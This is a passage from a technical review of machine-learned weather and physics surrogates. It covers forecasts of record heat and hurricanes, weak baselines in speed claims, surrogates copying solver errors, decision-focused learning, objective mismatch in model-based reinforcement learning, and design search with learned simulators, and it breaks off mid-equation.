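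HRES did better in a parallel study, summarised by Biegert and colleagues, that compared it with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on the records of 2022. The study used the same set of analyses to start the forecasts and to verify them. HRES came first on record days alone. It also came first on the weighted potential score at short lead times, a result that the forecaster's dilemma cannot explain, but it was not consistently ahead at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

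The potential score has another limitation, which matters most for records. The fitted distributions contain only outcomes from the data used to fit them. Biegert and colleagues fit them after the event, so the data include the record days. A real-time forecaster would have to fit them to past years, and the distributions would then give every new record a probability of zero. Biegert and colleagues show that all models would get the same score in that case. GraphCast's good result means that its forecasts were relatively high before record heat, but turning them into a usable warning of an unprecedented temperature would need a different method.

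### AI ensembles in the heat of 2022

An ensemble avoids most of these difficulties because it already gives probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 (FGN) and WeatherGen, the operational form of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, for lead times of up to five days. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's analyses, and Wessel and colleagues checked them against ECMWF's operational analysis. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017 at the same place, month and hour.

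The comparison also includes a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a simple statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output. The table gives scores at a lead time of three days, except in the last row, which covers all lead times. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not.

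| | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ECMWF ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, improvement on ECMWF | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Brier score for records, improvement on ECMWF | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Actual records per record predicted | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The last row is the weakest evidence, though the most striking, because it counts only days when a record fell. The corrected ECMWF ensemble misses as few records as WeatherNext 2 does, partly because it predicts records far too often. The Brier score and the ratio of actual to predicted records include false alarms, and the AI ensembles are clearly better on both.

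In forecasts made 12 and 36 hours before the July 2022 heatwave peaked in London, every member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted a temperature below the one observed. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it. For Brussels, their early forecasts were too hot, but later ones corrected this.

The choice of reference affects this study as much as it affects Zhang and colleagues'. In 2022 ERA5 contains 622,799 records and the operational analysis 795,818, but they share only 317,268. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles were no longer consistently better. ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, which falls at night over most land, but the AI ensembles did at 84 hours. The two Google systems had been fine-tuned on the operational analysis. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5,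 and tested on 2020, clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble against ERA5 but did worst against the operational analysis.

Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against records at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7 and 16 per cent. The AI ensembles missed between 50 and 52 per cent of station records, meaning that the record was above every ensemble member, while ECMWF's missed 62 to 63 per cent. This gap was much smaller than before. A forecast for a whole grid cell cannot match every thermometer in it, so some of these misses were unavoidable. The station results support the ranking but suggest a smaller advantage for the AI models than the headline figures do.

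The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues point out that temperature near the ground is unusually smooth. They leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. ECMWF has also refined its ensemble's grid since 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues used WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 from a version trained on data through 2021. If Wessel and colleagues used the same version, some of their records may fall within the range of its training data, because their baseline stops at 2017.

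Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles over land in 2022, counting records against 1979 to 2021. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast, and U-Cast, which is fine-tuned on the CRPS. Scored against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble for record heat and cold at every lead time from two to ten days. At two days, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 per cent better than ECMWF's for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. For wind, three of the ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better, while the small GenCast was 29 per cent worse.

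In forecasts of record heat two days ahead, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement in score came from days when no record fell, because it gave less probability to heat that never arrived. Its score hardly changed on days when records did fall. Fewer false alarms help anyone who has to act on warnings, but they do not show that a model can predict a record. The other three ensembles did improve on record days. For cold far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 also did much better than ECMWF's ensemble on days when such cold occurred.

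The AI ensembles' advantage over ECMWF's ensemble grew as the heat threshold rose further above the old record. At two standard deviations above it, they improved the score by 55 to 62 per cent, but such heat occurred in only 28 cases, some of them probably neighbouring grid cells in one heatwave. Judged against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble predicted heat that severe about eight times too often, so its false alarms partly explain the growing advantage.

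### Recent hurricane seasons

Newer systems have reduced the weakness in forecasting tropical cyclone intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WN-C, an ensemble whose forecasts Google has published in real time since June 2025. Over 2023 to 2025, its ensemble-mean forecasts were more accurate than those of ECMWF's ensemble for track and those of HAFS, a specialised hurricane model, for intensity. The gain amounts to a day or more of lead time. WN-C's developers did the evaluation, and if they entered HAFS as a single simulation, which is how it normally runs, WN-C's ensemble mean had a built-in advantage in average error. WN-C's well-calibrated wind probabilities are better evidence, since taking a mean cannot produce them.

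*DaYu-TC* (2026) feeds a global AI forecast into a regional AI model with a finer grid. For 16 cyclones in the western North Pacific in 2023, its three-day forecasts had 26 per cent less error in central pressure than ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts and 12 per cent less in maximum wind. Its wind forecasts were better than ECMWF's only between two and four days ahead. The same regional model, without retraining, cut the wind error of three other global AI models by 23 to 29 per cent. Their smooth forecasts must therefore have contained information about the cyclones' strength that their own wind fields did not show. The potential CRPS suggests the same for heat.

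### Events missing from the training data

A different loss can undo smoothing, but it can't make up for missing examples, because training calculates the loss only on past weather. Two networks can make the same forecasts for every storm in the record but quite different ones for a stronger storm. Squared error and the CRPS would give both networks the same scores on the recorded storms, even if one would forecast the stronger storm better.

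Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones. Messori and colleagues report that the network then struggled to predict storms of Category 5, the highest class. Zhang and colleagues add that its cyclone forecasts improve substantially when the training data include such storms. Smoothing alone cannot explain that difference, because the comparison changes the training data. Scher and Messori (2019) found a similar failure in a much simpler system, the Lorenz '63 attractor. A network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly, but when they removed part of it from the training data, the network performed very badly on that part.

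A local record is a much milder test than an event that is new to the whole planet. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London in 2022, but the networks had learned from other places where it was common. GraphCast and AIFS forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. Sun and colleagues attribute this success to similar events in other regions, and call the effect translocation. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* borrows the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the historical record. A network that can forecast a regional gray swan may still fail on one that is new to the whole planet.

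Neither count of broken records distinguishes these cases. Zhang and colleagues treat a value outside the local range as a test of extrapolation, and Dubai's rain would also qualify. The atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

### Where the two sides still differ

Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have much the same difficulty with unprecedented events as deterministic models, because both learn from the same decades of ERA5. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may be limited in this way, but find that the models' probability forecasts of record heat are currently no worse than ECMWF's. For heat, the results from 2022 favour Wessel and colleagues. Those results have little bearing on the strongest hurricanes, for which the withheld-storm experiment is more relevant.

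The two sides also disagree about which forecast to judge. A temperature read directly from a GraphCast map before record heat will probably be too low, and Zhang and colleagues measured that error correctly. Wessel and colleagues reply that the raw map is the wrong forecast to judge because most weather services work with ensembles and statistical corrections. Which of them is right depends on which forecast a particular user receives.

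Messori and colleagues conclude in their review, which excluded preprints, that the peer-reviewed literature still favours physics-based models for record-breaking events. They note that almost all the studies of these events used deterministic models trained on squared error. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, says in a KIT press release (2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". In one respect this is hardly disputed, since the AI ensembles in Wessel and colleagues' test start from analyses that a physics-based system produces.

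Results for wind and rain remain the least settled. HRES keeps its advantage on observed wind records under either reference, and the AI ensembles differ widely on wind. Neither ensemble study covers rain. Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the models. Doing this with an AI ensemble would show how much its skill on records depends on training on similar events.

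## Surveys and tests of baselines, reference data and speed claims

Most learned fluid simulators get their training data from a numerical solver, a program that computes approximate solutions to the equations of flow. Developers usually also test the network against the same solver's output and compare its running time with the solver's. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) separates these roles. The distinction matters because a slow solver makes the network look fast, while an inaccurate one puts errors into both the training data and the test.

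### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A solver runs faster if its user accepts a larger error, for example by using a coarser grid. A claim that a network is 1,000 times faster than a solver therefore means little unless the two are equally accurate. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal running time. The second is to compare with a method that is efficient for the equation being solved. They call a baseline weak if the comparison breaks either rule.

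McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or a stand-in such as grid resolution, with that of a standard solver. Their search, which ended on 1 April 2023, covered the publication lists of 258 authors and all articles citing two key papers. It produced 358 candidates, of which 82 qualified. They excluded weather and climate. They also excluded physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn by reducing the error in the equation itself, because earlier work had shown that standard solvers beat them at this task.

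Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed to beat a standard solver, and 60 of those (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. Of the 60, 35 broke only the first rule. The other 25 used an inefficient solver, and a few of them broke both rules. McGreivy and Hakim judged 14 of the remaining 16 comparisons fair and had doubts about the other two. These verdicts are their own, but they did not count a baseline as weak when they were unsure. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

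McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons in ten articles with stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed the network in seven. One of the three networks that kept an advantage was the Fourier neural operator (FNO), a widely used design that processes a field as a sum of waves. Its lead in a two-dimensional flow problem fell from about 1,000-fold to sevenfold when McGreivy and Hakim replaced a solver on a 64 × 64 grid with one that has 7 × 7 cells and stores more detail in each. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

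The evidence of selective reporting is less clear. In a random sample of 232 articles whose abstracts mention positive or negative results, 220 mention only positive ones and none mentions only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 articles with 60 on PINNs, whose authors presumably knew that their method was slower. Speed appears in the abstracts of 80 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second. But the search for the first group selected only articles that compare speeds. Of the seven PINN articles that do so, five mention the comparison in the abstract, which is nearly the same rate. Three articles provide more direct evidence, because they report a weak baseline in the abstract and a stronger one later in the text.

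The figure of 79 per cent describes published comparisons rather than the networks themselves. A network that was compared with a weak baseline may still be faster than a strong one, and only a new test of that network can settle the question. The FNO, for example, was still seven times faster when it was re-tested. The review left out GraphCast and other weather models, so the figure does not apply to them. A survey can, however, show that the same two mistakes occur throughout a literature, which re-testing one model cannot do.

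### Later reviews and re-tests

Johannes Brandstetter, whose own network was among the ten, accepted that fair comparison is a problem and, in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), called for stronger benchmark problems. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, reply that learned models have had many practical successes, for example in weather prediction. McGreivy and Hakim did not examine weather, so their criticism and those successes could both hold.

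Nobody seems to have repeated the count for fluid papers published since April 2023, so it is hard to say whether practice has improved. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still warns of inflated claims from weak baselines, and attributes many of them to a lack of expertise in numerical methods. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, find that none of the main benchmark suites combines strong classical baselines, baselines from reduced-order models (simplified solvers that need less computation and are usually built from earlier solutions), and tests outside the training conditions. Model rankings can also depend on the suite. The FNO beats the U-Net, another common design, on all eleven tasks in one suite but on only 20 per cent of the tasks in another.

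A neighbouring field has had a more recent check. Topology optimisation decides where to put material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, re-tested a generative model called OAT and changed the comparison one step at a time:

| Comparison | OAT's speed-up |
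|---|---|
| Times published with the method | 134 |
| Both released programs on one workstation | 78.6 |
| Efficient version of the same classical algorithm | 18.6 |
| Efficient version, stopped once its design is as stiff as OAT's | 3.5 |

The last figure is the most favourable to the classical program, because Yang and Wang found the stopping point after the run. They also audited 28 speed claims from a random sample of articles. Language models classified 8 as lacking evidence of equal design quality, while Yang and Wang counted 11. Both shares are well below 79 per cent, but they cover a different field and a narrower fault, so the lower shares are not evidence of progress.

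### When a network repays its cost

Even at equal accuracy, the time per prediction leaves out the cost of producing data and training the network. If preparation takes a time $C$, and one solution takes $c_{\text{solver}}$ with the solver and $c_{\text{net}}$ with the network, the network saves time only after

$$N^*=\frac{C}{c_{\text{solver}}-c_{\text{net}}}$$

uses. Huang and colleagues apply this to an example in the original FNO paper. The network takes 0.005 seconds and the solver 2.2, a 440-fold difference, but preparation takes about 12 hours. The application needs 30,000 solutions, which take about 12 hours in total with the FNO and just over 18 with the solver. The overall gain is therefore about 1.5-fold, and the network breaks even after roughly 20,000 uses.

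Comparing against a weak baseline understates the number of uses needed to break even. If the solver were only seven times slower than the network, as in McGreivy and Hakim's re-test, it would take 0.035 seconds. With the same 12 hours of preparation, the network would need about 1.4 million uses to break even.

Huang and colleagues also measured break-even for flow through a porous material. No FNO with an error below 1 per cent broke even before about 31,000 uses. With 1,000 training examples on the finest grid, it took about 920,000 uses to break even. The FNO's accuracy depended mainly on the number of training examples, so a finer grid made it slower without making it much more accurate, and a fast solver on a coarse grid could still match it.

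### A fast component in a slow simulation

Many developers replace only one part of a simulation with a network. Suppose a simulation takes 100 minutes, of which 20 go to that part. A network ten times faster cuts the total to 82 minutes, a speed-up of 1.22. A network that took no time at all would cut it to 80, so the speed-up can never exceed 100/80 = 1.25. In general, if the part takes a share $f$ of the runtime and the network makes it $s$ times faster,

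$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{1-f+f/s}\;<\;\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a program is limited by that part's share of the total runtime. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, met this limit in a simulation of the collapse of a massive star. Their network replaces the routine that calculates how neutrinos and matter affect each other in each grid cell. The equations are stiff (some quantities adjust much faster than others), so the routine has to find each solution by repeated approximation. It takes longer per call than any other physics routine. In early planning, they mistook this time per call for a share of the total runtime and hoped for a 2.7-fold speed-up. They later measured the share at 16.9 per cent on the processor that sets the pace, which limits the speed-up to about 1.2-fold. With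 a network 5.8 times faster per call, the total time was about the same as with the original routine.

The network also failed inside the simulation, although on held-out data it had an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the electron fraction, the number of electrons per proton or neutron. It crashed within tens of steps, and a version that predicted every output lasted only two. The network's error in the energy of the matter was about 5,500 times larger than the typical change in one step. The simulation then calculated density from the faulty energy, and the density fell by a factor of 100.

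Calculating the energy from other predicted quantities extended the run to 102 steps. With further changes to the training, five networks lasted a median of 1,086 steps, but this phase of the collapse takes 53,203 steps. Accuracy on stored data did not help to choose between networks. Across fourteen of them, its correlation with how long they lasted was close to zero after Thümmler and Kuroda allowed for the difference between two families of network. Two versions whose errors differed by 3 per cent lasted 56 and 397 steps.

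A common safeguard is to send unfamiliar cells back to the original routine. This prevented crashes, but it sent back about 97 per cent of cells or more, and the simulation ran slightly slower than without the network. One run with this safeguard would have passed a test that counted only crashes, but after 6,000 steps the density at the star's centre was 19.9 per cent too low, even though the network had handled only 0.12 per cent of cells.

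The 16.9 per cent share is specific to this code. Thümmler and Kuroda cite another star simulation in which nuclear reactions take 59.5 per cent of the runtime, so the maximum speedup there would be about 2.5 times. A learned weather model has no such limit, because it replaces the whole calculation.

### Copying the solver's errors

Running a network inside the original code reveals instability, but not errors the network has copied from that code. Patel (2026), in *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, looked for copied errors in a very simple flow, a pattern that drifts at constant speed without changing shape. The exact solution is known, and two standard solvers differ from it in different ways. The upwind scheme weakens short waves, while Crank–Nicolson keeps their strength but moves them too slowly.

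Patel trained identical networks on 4,000 examples from each solver and 4,000 from the exact solution. He then fed each network one wave at a time and measured how much one step weakened and delayed it. These are the averages for FNOs over the shorter half of the waves, with a starting strength of 1:

| Training data | Strength in the data | Strength from the network | Lag in the data (radians) | Lag from the network (radians) |
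|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwind | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Exact solution | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |

The last row shows that the network can learn the true motion. When its training data came from a solver, it learned that solver's errors instead. Patel needed two solvers because networks often damp short waves anyway, which could be mistaken for copying the upwind scheme. That tendency would not produce the Crank–Nicolson lag.

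A test on upwind data would rank the two networks in the wrong order. The network trained on exact data keeps short waves at nearly full strength, so it would have an average error of about 0.6 on each, while the network that copied the upwind scheme would score almost perfectly. A test on ERA5 can also give the wrong ranking, because its storm gusts are too weak.

Patel found similar copying in networks trained on the Burgers equation, a simple model of waves that steepen as they move. The networks' outputs were 5 to 27 times closer to those of the solver they were trained on than to those of a more accurate solver. Both tests are one-dimensional and concern single steps. In longer Burgers runs, the networks' own smoothing mattered more than the copied errors.

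### Networks more accurate than their training data

Koehler and Thuerey show that a network trained only on an inaccurate solver need not copy its errors and can be more accurate than that solver. One of their examples is diffusion, such as heat spreading along a rod, which weakens short waves faster than long ones. For a wave $n$ grid intervals long, let $\theta=2\pi/n$. One step should multiply the wave's strength by $e^{-\gamma\theta^2/2}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the time step, the grid and the material. The solver multiplies it by $1/(1+\gamma(1-\cos\theta))$. The learned model uses the simpler factor $1-a(1-\cos\theta)$, and training sets only $a$.

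With $\gamma=0.5$ and training only on waves eight intervals long, $a$ comes out at 0.436, and the three factors are:

| Wavelength | Exact | Solver | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 intervals (in training) | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 4 intervals (not in training) | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.564 |

The learned model has the same error as the solver at the trained wavelength. At the shorter wavelength, the solver's error grows to 0.127, but the model's is only 0.024 because its simpler form happens to extrapolate better. This advantage depends on the model having a suitable form and the solver being clearly wrong at the new wavelength. Patel's training data contained waves of many lengths, so his networks could learn the solver's error at each of them.

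Errors can also build up more slowly in a network than in its solver. When Koehler and Thuerey trained and tested larger networks on the same kinds of starting state, the solver was at least as accurate on the first step, but nearly every network design was more accurate later in the rollout. Patel's single-step measurements would not detect this.

Koehler and Thuerey's most realistic example uses the Burgers equation and a solver that stops its calculations early to save time. As a result, the solver moves shocks, the sharp fronts that form as waves steepen, at the wrong speed. They trained a U-Net on only the first, smooth states from this solver. In rollouts, the U-Net moved shocks more accurately than the solver, but only for a limited number of steps. If the test data had come from the same solver, this improvement would have counted as an error. This result and Patel's are both reasons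 to test against a more accurate reference.

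## Decisions, planning and design that rely on a learned model

Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision if it leaves out something the decision depends on. Suppose a fruit grower can pay 1 to protect a crop worth 10, and frost will destroy the crop if it is unprotected. Protection pays when the chance of frost is above 10 per cent. On two nights the mean forecast is 2 °C, but the possible temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C on one night and 3 °C on the other. If they follow a normal distribution, the grower faces these odds:

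| Spread of possible temperatures | Chance of frost | Expected loss without protection | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2.3% | 0.23 | 1 |
| 3 °C | 25% | 2.52 | 1 |

The grower should protect only on the night with the wider spread. Over the two nights, this costs 1.23 on average, compared with 2 for always protecting and 2.75 for never protecting. But a perfect network trained on squared error would predict 2 °C for both nights, so a grower who sees only that number has to treat them the same way.

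A more realistic single forecast would not solve the problem. If the forecast were a random draw from the possible temperatures, it would be below freezing about one time in four on the uncertain night. A grower who protected the crop only then would lose 2.14 on average, compared with 1 for always protecting on such nights. An ensemble trained on the CRPS would give the grower the probability of frost directly, provided its probabilities are accurate near freezing.

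The choice of quantity to predict matters here as much as the choice of training loss. Liu (2026) explains in *Decision-Focused Learning* that a decision-maker needs only the conditional mean of an uncertain quantity if the cost is linear in that quantity. The grower's cost is not linear in temperature, because it jumps at 0 °C. It is linear in a variable that equals 1 if frost occurs and 0 otherwise, and the mean of that variable is the chance of frost. A network trained on squared error to predict this variable instead of temperature would therefore give the grower the probability they need.

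### Training on the cost of the decision

Decision-focused learning trains a model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed a version for problems such as choosing the fastest route when travel times are uncertain. Their loss, now usually called regret, is

$$\text{regret}=c^{\top}w^*(\hat c)-c^{\top}w^*(c),$$

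where $c$ is the list of actual costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, and $w^*$ the decision that would be cheapest under the costs in brackets. Regret is the extra cost of acting on the prediction instead of the truth.

Suppose one road takes 30 minutes and another takes 40. If a model predicts 39 and 38 minutes, its errors are only 9 and 2 minutes, but a driver who relies on it takes the slower road and loses 10 minutes. If it predicts 10 and 60, both errors are 20 minutes, but the driver takes the faster road and loses no time.

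Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 data points, in which the travel times on two roads follow curves but the model can only fit straight lines. The lines with the lowest squared error follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who relies on them takes the slower road over a range of conditions. With the lines that have the lowest regret, the driver always takes the faster road, even though those lines look nothing like the data.

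Regret is hard to train on. If a model predicts 39 and 38 minutes, changing the 39 to 38.5 leaves the regret at 10, and the regret falls to zero only when the order of the two roads reverses. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes the loss as flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradient rarely shows the optimiser which way to move the parameters. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute, SPO+, that is never smaller than the regret and has no jumps. For a choice between two roads it simplifies to

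$$\max\big(0,\;\text{true gap}-2\times\text{predicted gap}\big),$$

where both gaps are the time on the slower road minus the time on the faster one. For the roads that take 30 and 40 minutes, the losses are:

| Predicted minutes | Mean squared error | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 and 38 | 42.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 34 and 36 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 and 60 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ is also a proxy, since the second prediction leads to the right road but still has a positive loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ also minimises regret if the probabilities are fully known and the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Travel times with occasional long delays would not meet the symmetry condition, because their distribution is lopsided.

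In their experiments on shortest routes, the benefit of training on decisions grew as the model became less able to represent the true pattern of costs. When that pattern was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained on SPO+ beat random forests, a much more flexible method. In *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020) trained decision trees on regret to predict travel times and clicks on news articles. These trees were simpler than trees trained on prediction error and gave better decisions.

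These results come from small models, and the advantage may shrink with large ones. The costs in these problems are linear, so predicting the conditional mean, which minimizes expected squared error, leads to the best decision. Training on regret helps when the model cannot match the conditional mean, because it puts the remaining errors where they do little harm. Liu notes that a model that can represent the truth can learn more slowly from regret than from prediction error, because regret discards much of the information in the data. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) supports this account by showing that the gradient of regret is the gradient of squared error with the parts that do not affect the decision removed.

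The main drawback is that the model is specific to one decision. Regret does not change if every predicted time is multiplied by the same positive number, so a model trained on regret alone may choose the right road but be useless for estimating an arrival time. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing regret with squared error to avoid such predictions.

This is a serious limitation for a weather service with many users. A second grower who pays 5 to protect the same crop should act only if the chance of frost is above 50 per cent, which it is not on either of the two nights. A model trained on the first grower's regret needs to learn only whether the chance is above 10 per cent, which does not help the second grower. Well-calibrated probabilities would help both.

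### Objective mismatch in control

A robot or other controller makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network first learns to predict how a system responds to actions. A planner then uses the network to search for actions that earn a high reward, such as points for keeping a pole upright. The network's training loss does not include the reward.

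Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. Their networks output a probability distribution for the next state and were trained to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability density that this distribution gives to the state that followed. To choose actions, the planner tried many action sequences in the network and kept those with the highest predicted reward.

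Researchers compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 cart-pole networks and 2,400 half-cheetah networks. When they measured likelihood on runs by an expert controller, networks with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. When they measured it on states spread over the whole range of possibilities, there was no clear trend. Accuracy therefore matters for control mainly in the states that a good controller visits, and an average over all possible states can hide errors in those few states.

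Lambert and colleagues also showed that a single network's reward can fall sharply with no loss of likelihood. They took a cart-pole network that earned a reward of 176, out of a maximum of 180, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters, that would lower the reward but not the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. This is strong evidence that likelihood does not determine control performance. However, the search was designed to find a bad network, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

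Another experiment tested control after every pass through the training data. Cart-pole networks trained on the full range of states reached high rewards and then got worse, although their validation loss was still falling slowly after 500 passes. Better validation data might have caught this overoptimisation, because the networks' error on states from actual control runs began to rise before the reward fell.

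The proposed remedy gives more weight in the loss to states near the best known path. With small training sets, this improved control of the cart-pole. But someone must already know a good path, and a network trained only on states very close to that path performs badly once the controller strays from it. The turbulence simulators had a similar problem when their own errors took them to unfamiliar states.

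Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the many remedies that followed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable for a single task, where a network can safely specialise in the states that arise in that task, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

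### Training a simulator against its worst errors

Likelihood can also direct a network's effort to details that have no effect on the task. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room in which a television shows static. A network trained to predict everything may devote much of its capacity to the static and predict the objects that matter less accurately. They propose a different objective:

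$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|.$$

Here $M$ is the real system, $\hat M$ is the simulator, and $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions). $V_\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best simulator has the smallest worst-case error in predicted reward across all policies. It can ignore the static completely. Dann and colleagues propose the same kind of objective for reward models, which predict how people will judge a language model's answers.

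Trying every policy is impossible, so the method replaces the inner search with an easier one. The largest error in predicted reward is provably at most a constant times the largest total of one-step prediction errors that any policy can accumulate. Standard reinforcement learning can search for a policy with a large total by treating prediction error as the reward. The method runs this policy in the real system to collect data where the simulator is wrong, retrains the simulator, and repeats. But this gives up part of the original idea, because some one-step errors do not affect the reward. The policy might spend its time collecting data on those, such as errors in predicting what the television will show.

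In the first comparison, the initial training data for five control tasks contained few examples of difficult events such as feet hitting the ground or joints reaching their limits. In these sensitive conditions, a network trained in the standard way had errors 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. For the pendulum, the new method reduced the error in sensitive conditions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, so a developer who looked only at the average would have rejected the more useful simulator.

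The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the loss, because the standard network learned only from the initial data while the new method also collected new examples. For the half-cheetah, average error fell by a factor of 1.73 and error in sensitive conditions by a factor of 1.74, which suggests that better data improved the whole simulator.

A second experiment tested whether policies trained entirely inside a learned simulator would work outside it. Both methods collected a million steps of data. Policies trained in the new simulators came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard simulators failed on three. As before, the methods differed in both their loss and their data collection, since the standard method gathered its data by pursuing reward. The policies were tested in a physics simulation, so the result does not show that such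 policies would work on a physical robot.

Changing the data may well matter more, as the choice of training states did in Dai and colleagues' turbulence experiment. Similarly, Liu argues that for single decisions, examples near the point where the best choice changes are the most informative, while examples far from it mostly improve predictions that aren't needed for the decision.

### Searching a learned simulator for designs

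Engineers can use a learned simulator to search for a design, such as a wing with low drag. A search program generates a shape, uses the simulator to predict its drag, changes the shape to lower the prediction, and repeats. The simulator's error on the chosen shape can be much larger than its average error. Suppose 1,000 shapes all have the same true drag, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The shape with the lowest predicted drag will appear to have about 3.2 per cent less drag than average, although its true drag is the same. A search that can change the shape freely may do worse, because it can reach shapes unlike any in the training data, where the simulator's errors are much larger.

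*Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators* (Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a search can still work well. Allen and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which represent a fluid as connected points, to predict one step at a time. They then searched for tools that catch or guide water, landscapes that direct a stream into pools, and an aerofoil (a wing's cross-section) with low drag. The landscapes had 625 adjustable heights. Because the networks are differentiable, the search could calculate how each adjustment would change the final result, even over hundreds of steps. The team then evaluated the designs with the conventional solver that had supplied the training data.

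The designs performed well. For the aerofoil, using a single network led to a drag coefficient of 0.01919, and averaging over five networks lowered it to 0.01898. DAFoam, a specialised program for this kind of problem, reached 0.01902. In the water-guiding tasks, designs found with the learned simulator scored 4 to 38 per cent better than designs found by random sampling in the conventional solver. That solver cannot supply gradients, so the two sets of designs came from different search methods. The comparison shows that a better search can more than make up for the simulator's errors, but not that the simulator was more accurate than the solver.

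The water-guiding result is surprising because the training scenes contained only one to four straight barriers, while the designs included curved tools with many joints. Allen and colleagues suspect that the network still worked because it had learned local rules for how water meets a surface, and each short piece of a curved tool resembles a straight barrier. They also suggest that adding noise during training made the predictions more stable and the gradients smoother. Averaging over several networks should help too, since networks trained on different data are less likely to share the same error. But the quality of the designs began to fall when the simulations ran beyond about 225 steps.

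*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a similar search could fail. In this kind of fusion, lasers compress a small fuel pellet, and the energy released depends on how the laser's power varies over about three nanoseconds. The physics code LILAC calculates the result for a given pulse. The researchers trained one network on a million simulations to imitate LILAC, with an average error of 1.4 per cent, and used it to train a second network that generates pulses.

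For a pulse $l$ and desired results $m$, let $S(l)$ be the imitating network's prediction and $T(l)$ the result from LILAC. Then

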